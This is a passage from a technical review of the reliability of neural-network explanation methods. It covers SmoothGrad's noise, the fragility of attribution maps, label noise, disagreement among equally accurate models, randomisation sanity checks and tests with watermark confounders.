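Smilkov et al. found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that the maps hardly changed after 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because nobody had true maps to compare them with. They also acknowledged that the specks might accurately reflect how the network decides.

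In the rippled example, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ covers several ripples, and the average slope is 1, as it should be. But the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 still has a standard error of about 1. SmoothGrad therefore has the same kind of sampling error as LIME and SHAP, and it shrinks at the same rate. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error falls with the square root of the number of samples.

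With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad would give the exact gradient of a smoothed version of $f$ rather than of $f$ itself, as Sarpong and Commey explain. Each output of the smoothed version is a weighted average of the nearby outputs of $f$. This holds only if the slopes keep their signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values give clearer pictures of everyday objects, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce slopes of opposite sign. But if someone takes absolute values before averaging, the ripples no longer cancel, and the example gives about 6.4 instead of 1.

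The noise level also decides which features look important. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter, like a radio tuner that lets through one range of frequencies. Taking the gradient amplifies fast variation in the model and adding noise suppresses it, so what remains depends on $\sigma$. Consider

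$$f(a, b) = a + 0.1 \sin(20b)$$

at $a = b = 0$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed slopes are 1 for $a$ and 1.96 for $b$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they are 1 and 0.27, and the ranking has reversed. Each ranking is right for changes of a certain size: a step of 0.05 in $b$ raises the output more than the same step in $a$, while a step of 0.2 in $b$ lowers it. A map without its noise level therefore leaves out part of the statement. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose calculating a standard noise level from the model, or combining maps from several levels, so that users can't pick the picture they like best.

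Averaging over more noisy copies doesn't remove every error. In the shifted example, gradient times input still averages to 2 in one encoding and 12 in the other, because the noise has a mean of zero. Kindermans and colleagues confirmed on the digits that SmoothGrad is sensitive to the shift whenever the underlying method is. Averaging is also little help where the function is flat. The function that motivated integrated gradients is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so at $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, a noisy copy would have to land five standard deviations away to reach the slope.

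Added noise can also cause errors. About half the noisy copies of a black pixel have values below black, which no real image contains, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, raises the possibility that input noise moves the highlighted region instead of just making it brighter or dimmer. Averaging would then smear the region. For example, a bright spot that lands on five different pixels in five maps would become five faint spots.

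### Tiny changes to the input

The same steep local variation means that an explanation can change when the input barely does. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested this on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. It covered gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 brightness levels left the label unchanged, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps didn't change much, so this result matters most to people who read individual pixels.

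Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a truck, Ghorbani and colleagues moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Influence functions were also fragile. On pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five after an attack.

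Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images to make their explanation maps match any target they chose. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog almost invisibly so that its map looked like that of a cat photograph, while the network's output stayed nearly constant. The manipulation worked for six explanation methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation.

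Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. They prove that this change is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In rectifier networks the surface has kinks, where the curvature is unlimited. Rounding off the kinks when computing the explanation restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two techniques are equivalent for a one-layer network when the noise has a suitable distribution.

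Another option is to change the network itself. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) describes training that penalises unstable attributions. Networks trained this way resisted the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues much better, at the cost of a small drop in accuracy. The explanation method is the same as before, so the improvement must come from a smoother model. (Training the same model again can also change its explanations, which is a separate source of noise.)

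This supports Ghorbani and colleagues' interpretation of their own results. If two nearly identical images get different gradient maps, both maps can be correct, because the network's slope changes quickly between them. But the attacks refute the broader claim that a map shows which features the network uses to recognize trucks in general.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to the usual stability tests because a model may process two images differently even when they look alike to us. In one of their examples, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 1,000 copies of an image left only about 25 correctly classified. An explanation that stayed the same across all those copies would fail to reflect a real change in the model's output. They propose comparing only inputs that are close together and get nearly the same score for the predicted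 class.

That fixes one fault in the tests, but the rippled function would still fail. At $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00314$ its outputs are 0 and 0.00314, while its slopes are 11 and −9, and both slopes are correct. A method can also easily be stable without being right. As Patel notes, a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

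## Noise in the data and in the trained model

A model learns from a limited number of cases, and some of the patterns in them arise by chance or from wrong labels and bad readings. If the model uses such a pattern, a faithful attribution will show it, even when the attribution has no sampling error. The attribution describes the model correctly but misleads anyone who takes it as evidence about other cases.

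### Chance patterns and bad measurements

Suppose a hospital records 100 features for each of 100 patients, and none of the features has anything to do with the outcome. A researcher tests every feature for a correlation with the outcome at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, she should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false findings, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

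This is the multiple-comparison problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature then has to pass at the 0.05% level, and the chance of any false finding drops to about 4.9%.

Training a model similarly searches for correlations, but without keeping count of how many are tested. With 100 patients, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the strongest of 100 such correlations is typically about 0.27. If a linear model keeps only that feature, and both the feature and the outcome have a standard deviation of 1, the feature's weight is 0.27. For a patient two standard deviations above average, the SHAP value is 0.54. This is exactly how much the feature contributes to the model's prediction, even though the feature is useless for predicting the outcome in new patients.

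Permutation importance can expose the accidental correlation if the researcher computes it on new patients. Shuffling the feature raises the squared error by about 2 × 0.27² ≈ 0.15 among the 100 training patients, but makes no difference on average among new ones. SHAP doesn't reveal the problem even on new patients, because it compares the model's outputs with each other and never with the true outcomes. The feature therefore gets scores just as large for new patients as for the training patients.

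*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that added noise features to real data, retrained the models and computed SHAP values for groups of 50 test cases. When a model was uncertain because it had too little relevant training data, SHAP assigned much more of the total importance to the noise features. Low certainty is therefore a reason to distrust the model's explanation as well as its prediction.

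More data wouldn't help with measurement error. Suppose the severity of a lung disease depends only on dust, and a worker's job grade has a correlation of 0.8 with dust but no effect of its own. All three have a standard deviation of 1. If the dust meter is exact, the best linear model gives the dust reading a weight of 1 and job grade a weight of 0. If the meter adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.4. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.8, the weights are 0.36 and 0.51, so job grade has the larger weight.

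The job grade belongs in the model because it helps correct errors in the meter's readings. But a safety officer who reads the scores as a ranking of hazards would look for the source of harm in the wrong place, even if the data covered a million workers.

### Wrong labels

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested label noise on 24 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 cases and two features. The outcome followed the two-coin rule (XOR), which needs both features, in half of the data sets and depended on $X_1$ alone in the rest. They flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels and trained small decision trees and random forests. The table shows the single trees' own importance scores for uncorrelated features. These scores measure how well each feature's splits separate the classes in the training data.

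| Rule | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Importance of $X_1$ | Importance of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| XOR | 25% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| XOR | 50% | 52% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| $X_1$ only | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $X_1$ only | 25% | 72% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| $X_1$ only | 50% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to just under 75%, the best possible, but the importances hardly changed. With half of them wrong, the labels are random and neither feature matters. The scores can't both be zero, though, because they are shares that add up to 1. A user who looked at 0.83 and 0.17 without checking the accuracy would think one feature mattered much more than the other.

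Accuracy can also mislead. In a variant with slightly correlated features and half the labels flipped, the tree gave all the importance to $X_2$, which plays no part in the rule, and still classified 58% of cases correctly. Ayad and colleagues had eight data sets with random labels like these and held out 200 cases from each for testing. The chance of scoring at least 58% on one or more of the eight by luck is about one in ten.

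Ayad and colleagues also compared six post-hoc methods and found that noise had the least effect on LIME and a similar method, though both gave too much importance to irrelevant features. Their comparison of explanations with the true feature importance under noise is hard to rely on, because they define that true importance as the feature's noise-free importance multiplied by the fraction of flipped labels. For XOR, this definition makes each feature twice as important at 50% noise as at 25%.

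Neural networks can memorise individual wrong labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports how much each training image contributed to a measure that rises as a network memorises. Images mislabelled by human annotators made up 39.7% of the data but 94.4% of the 100 largest contributors.

Several groups use such traces to find the errors. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) identifies suspect examples by their unusual attributions. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a wrong prediction back to specific regions of individual training images. Influence scores can rank training examples by how much harm they do, but *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that the ranking depends on which hypothetical change to the training data the score is meant to estimate. Attributions that reveal accidents in the data are useful to developers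 who are cleaning it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training usually has many possible results. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error $L(f)$ is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's error $L^*$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}$$

This set includes both the lung model that uses the dust entry and the one that uses the copy of that entry on the insurance form. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, so which one a hospital gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

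In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets. In some pools only the initial weights differed, in others only the order of the training data, and in others only dropout, which switches off random units during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, average accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% in every pool. Apicella and colleagues then took pairs of networks that gave the same input the same label and counted how many top-scoring features each pair shared.

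Their results confirm that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar attributions. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally agreed least, while on images the source of randomness mattered less. Pools with more near-best models didn't necessarily show less agreement. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside. Two networks with almost the same outputs can have very different slopes, as the rippled function showed, so some of the disagreement may come from the explanation method.

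Changing the type of model can affect explanations more than changing the seed does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, across 24 data sets, between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. The scores mostly agreed for models of the same type and differed mainly between types, such as trees and linear models. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor in the explanation was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear model.

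Two models that compute the same function must get the same SHAP values from the same background data. These models gave the same yes-or-no predictions on the data set, but they could still differ in their confidence scores and in their outputs for unusual combinations of features, and SHAP uses both. Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models persists with unlimited data if features interact. The proof assumes that tree models converge on the true function, so the counts are stronger evidence than the theorem.

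Whether the disagreement makes an explanation false depends on whether the claim is about one model or about the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. That is enough for a bank that has to explain a refusal, because the bank used one particular model, but not for a researcher who wants to know which features carry information about a disease, as the insurance form's score of zero showed.

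Fisher and colleagues propose that the researcher report the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any model in the set. For the dust entry and the form, the lowest would be zero, meaning that a good model can do without either one. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) used simulated data with a known answer and found that SHAP and LIME could get the direction or relative strength of effects wrong even when the model was accurate. It recommends checking whether equally accurate models agree.

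Agreement among models is a weaker check if they all learned from the same cases. In the hospital with 100 irrelevant features, models trained with different random seeds would all learn the same accidental correlation of 0.27. Resampling the same 100 patients wouldn't remove it either, because the resampled correlations would centre on 0.27, whereas correlations in new samples of 100 patients would centre on zero. Retraining with new seeds therefore measures the noise in training, but only new data can reveal accidental correlations in the old data. The two problems are also linked, because noisier data tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, as Apicella and colleagues note from earlier work.

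### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They used a standard analysis of the time to test many small regions of the brain separately, and some regions appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show that false positives can appear without it.

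*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and applies the name to any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The experiment passed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive, and some did at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

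According to the paper, this is the easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons removes it. That is clear for the correlations, but a probe's accuracy can also come from the input. Random layers don't erase the words of a review, so a probe can still learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. In the paper's view, this kind of case is harder because the result is well above chance but no better than a random network would give. Its other examples include attribution maps that still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised.

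The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The first two examples in the table come from LIME.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, data or settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | A coefficient that changes from run to run |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear fit that accounts for 54% of the variation in a forest's outputs |
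| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two redundant pathways in a network |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The measurement doesn't address the claim | "A probe can read sentiment here", reported as "the network computes sentiment here" |

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four. In its smallest example, a network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two internal units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher switches off parts of the network to find which ones produce the output. The output is always correct whether the researcher keeps only $A$, only $B$, or both. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

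A different experiment shows which explanation is correct. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "only $B$ matters" predicts 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out "only $A$ matters" in the same way, which leaves "both". More data from the original experiment would not have shown this. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

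### Comparing a result with random networks

The proposed safeguard against dead salmons is a test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised versions of it, and measures how well each explanation fits. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the fit for the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ the fit for random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

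If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper tested this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. For film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In the last task, probes on a small language model called Pythia predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings, the vectors that the model starts from, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and the final trained layers clearly beat the random ones.

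A failed test means that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that training put sentiment in BERT, though BERT may still use sentiment. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the embeddings.

At the 5% level, up to 5% of dead salmon still pass the test, although the paper states that none can remain after full randomisation. Testing many layers also brings back the multiple-comparison problem. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0042. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no layer can pass. A layer could pass only with at least 239 random networks.

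Comparison with random weights can't detect chance patterns that the model learned, either. The hospital's model does rely on its worthless feature, so it would differ from a random model and could pass the test. To detect the chance pattern, the researcher would have to shuffle the outcomes among the patients, retrain and see whether equally strong features turn up. Such features usually would, because the best of 100 irrelevant features typically reaches 0.27 by chance. The paper lists shuffled labels among its alternatives to random weights and stresses that each comparison answers a different question.

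### Sparse autoencoders

The same comparison has cast doubt on the evidence for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to a concept. To test this, they have another language model describe an item from examples, then use that description to judge which marked words activate the item.

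In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated interpretability scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for randomised copies of them. The scores were similar in many settings, and fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared. An earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores separated trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap for their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

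The descriptions of the random networks weren't necessarily wrong, because items from these networks tended to respond to one word or a few, which is easy to describe correctly. In trained networks, items in later layers were less tied to particular words. A high score therefore shows that a description fits an item, but doesn't prove that the model learned a concept. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

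In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's behaviour. However, one version let each dictionary direction move until its cosine similarity with its random start was 0.8. This leaves room for a learned component of 0.6, so good results from that version don't show that random directions alone are enough.

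Their test on artificial data is more direct because the true features are known. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. The paper's position is compatible with the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the goal is to find it, but the evidence then has to single out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest candidate, but this fails in the example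 with $A$ and $B$ because the two are equally simple.

Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function and leave causes out. According to the paper, this works for questions about what a network does on ordinary inputs, but not for claims that a component carries out a step of the computation, because checking those claims requires changing the component.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. The paper argues that without a random baseline, a test of usefulness can also reward a "dead salmon", a false explanation produced from noise. This is more a requirement for the pragmatist's test than an objection to pragmatism, and it is easy to meet. Some of the engineers doing the task can be given explanations of a randomised network, to see whether they do just as well as those given explanations of the trained one.

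The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. For example, a researcher can use SHAP to choose which of her 100 features to investigate, as long as she tests her choice on patients who were not in the model's training data.

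## Attribution maps that follow the image, not the model

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It turns a photograph of a bird into an outline of a bird without using any model. An explanation method that worked this way would produce plausible maps that were useless for finding out what a model does. Checks for sampling noise would not catch the problem, because the maps would be identical on every run.

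### Replacing a model's weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer or block at a time from the output back to the input, and recomputed the attribution maps after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, the largest classifier. A map that describes what the model has learned should change a lot as the weights are replaced.

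The maps of guided backpropagation hardly changed. This method computes the gradient, but on the way back through the network it sets negative values to zero at every rectifier. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the maps looked virtually the same whether the weights were trained or completely random. Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those of GradCAM, which scores coarse regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image.)

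Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten 0, although such a network can't have learned what distinguishes a 0 from other digits.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. Suppose 80% of an image is black, with black stored as 0. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the model. Suppose also that two models have unrelated random slopes at the other pixels, half of them negative. The rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 if we use absolute scores, because the maps agree on all the black pixels, and about 0 if we keep the signs. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same difference in real networks. The signed correlation fell to zero almost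 as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the absolute scores stayed similar and the bird in the photograph remained visible in the maps.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when they should have changed in the early layers, so the claim that these maps never change is too strong. But in their own tests, the maps stayed the same after they randomised the last layer, which distinguishes between the classes.

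### How a random network redraws its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves like this. Consider a small patch of the image, $y$, and many random filters that look at it. A rectifier passes on a filter's signal only if the filter's weights $w$ match the patch to some extent, meaning that $w \cdot y > 0$. The filters that pass this test vary widely, but on average they point in the same direction as the patch. For standard normal weights,

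$$E[\,w \mid w \cdot y > 0\,] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \; \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

For a patch of two pixels with values (0.6, 0.8), the average is about (0.48, 0.64), which is the patch itself at 80% strength.

Backpropagation adds up these filters, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the output. In a random network, half of those weights are negative, so the patch cancels out and noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum reproduces the patch, whichever class the user asks about. Repeating this for every patch approximately redraws the image.

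With a realistic number of filters, this works only if the patches are small. When Nie and colleagues tested a random network in which every unit took the whole image as input, even 70,000 units didn't reproduce a 64 × 64 picture as clearly as 64 convolutional filters did.

Training reduces the copy of the image to an outline, because filters in the first layer of a trained network respond mainly to edges and patches without edges drop out. Without its background, the map looks more like an explanation, but it still carries little information about the class. In tests on 10,000 images with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, guided backpropagation maps for two different classes were much closer to each other than plain gradient maps were. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed,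 but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They take this as evidence that gradients are sensitive to the class, but Ghorbani and colleagues had already changed gradient maps without changing the label.

Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation fail for a different reason. They pass back only positive contributions. For example, a network might have two neurons in each layer, with each neuron passing two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" with (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After five layers they are (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the two maps are practically the same.

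Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices turns every starting point into the same pattern at different strengths. They tested many methods that change the rules of backpropagation, using VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small third network. DeepLIFT passed because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other. The plain proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation also kept its information, since in rectifier networks it amounts to gradient times input. The common variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 failed. Whether layer-wise relevance propagation passes therefore depends on a setting that may not be reported with a published map.

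They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. People can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. The standard image collections have one kind of object per picture, so nobody sees that the map for "cat" would look much the same for "dog". And for some uses, ignoring the later layers may not matter much. For example, simple local features are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

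A map that looks like an edge detector's output isn't automatically false, though. Take a row of pixels $x_1, \dots, x_6$ and the model

$$f(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x_{i+1} - x_i - 0.5)$$

For the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). It marks only the edge, which is correct because this model responds only to sharp rises in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues show that a network with a single convolutional layer often has gradients like this, even with random weights.

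### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the test, because it determines both what the model learns and which images the experimenter explains. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network's map may well highlight it too. The two maps will then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

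They therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In one, they added shapes such as rectangles and circles to digits, then trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for the random ones.

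This evidence consists of example maps, with no measure of how similar they are. It also addresses a different question from the work on mechanisms, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different tasks. A network that doesn't need to recognise baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would show that. But the same method could still give nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a network that has to recognise both. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes the compatible view that these maps show the input information that a network used but don't score the inputs.

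Whether attribution maps follow the model also depends on its architecture. Sixt and colleagues tried a mixed form of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses the proportional rule in the final layers. In VGG-16, its maps changed when they randomised the weights, though mostly in the strength of whole regions rather than in the details. The mixed form didn't solve the problem in ResNet-50.

The choice of similarity measure can also affect the test's result, as the correlations of 0.98 and 0 show. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a newer type of network and found that the same maps were more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

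*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the use of the test to evaluate explanations. One weakness is that a method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass, since no two of its maps would be alike. Passing therefore shows only that something made the map change, while failing is more informative, but only on tasks where the map should change.

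### Cats, dogs and a watermark

A random network is also an extreme comparison. Users more often want to know whether they can use a map to distinguish a model that relies on a suspicious cue from one that works equally well without it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, including Haufe, 2026) tested this.

They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and a light, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. They trained networks in three settings:

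- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Balanced:** half of each had it.
- **No watermark:** none had it.

They repeated the training with five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. Guessing gets 0.5. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test data, but only 0.79 on balanced data and 0.86 on data without watermarks, so these networks had used the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

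Clark and colleagues then explained every test photograph twice, with the watermark and without it. They used five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from gradients), two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. For comparison, they also treated the output of an edge detector and the raw image itself as if they were explanations. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark,

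$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average of } |a_i| \text{ over the whole image}}$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a value of 2 means that it gets about 24% of the total importance. They considered five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What attracts importance | Expected result |
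|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | A cue that predicted the class in training | Confounded networks well above the others |
| Suppression | A nuisance that the network learned to subtract | Balanced networks well above those that never saw a watermark |
| Outliers | Something new to the network | High only for networks that never saw a watermark |
| Salience | Whatever stands out in the test image | High in all three settings whenever the watermark is there |
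| Null | None of these, or several together | No single pattern |

The next table gives the average relative importance for cat photographs with the watermark. The results for dogs were similar.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
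| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The edge detector scored 1.79 and the raw image scored 1.40, though neither uses a network. On the same cat photographs without the watermark, the five methods scored between 0.99 and 1.24.

Salience is the explanation that best fits these numbers. Across all three settings, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a confounder or a balanced nuisance in training explained 2–3%. A user who saw a value of 1.89 could not tell that the network relied on the watermark, because a network that didn't rely on it would have given 1.72. Watermarks placed at random positions gave similar results.

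### Inverted colours and changed lightness

Clark and colleagues next trained networks on the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 was darkest and 0 was brightest. The networks performed as well as before, but the watermark now lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave to its area. The same happened with integrated gradients, except in the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

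Gradient times input depends on which brightness is stored as zero, an arbitrary choice that Kindermans and colleagues described. A bright pixel stored as 0.8, with a slope of 1, gets a score of 0.8. Reversing the brightness scale changes the stored value to 0.2, and an equivalent network then has a slope of −1, so the absolute score is 0.2. The score has shrunk by three quarters, although the picture and the output are the same.

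A second study changed the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained in the confounded setting fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a bigger drop than with the watermark.

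Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, however the network was trained. For the confounded networks, the lower importance in darkened images is a false negative attribution, because darkness was evidence for "animal" and brightness was evidence for "vehicle". The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright images for the confounded networks and showed no noticeable difference for the others. This is what a user would want, although deconvolution does badly on randomisation tests.

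### How far the result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that "what the model learned during training appears to play a negligible role" in the importance scores. Their data don't support such a strong claim. The figure of 2–3% comes from data that include photographs without watermarks, for which the scores hardly differ between training settings. The published averages and standard errors imply that, for watermarked photographs alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains roughly 9–19% of the variation. Training explains 8–31% across all photographs when the comparison includes networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues also say that informativeness and novelty can't be completely dismissed.

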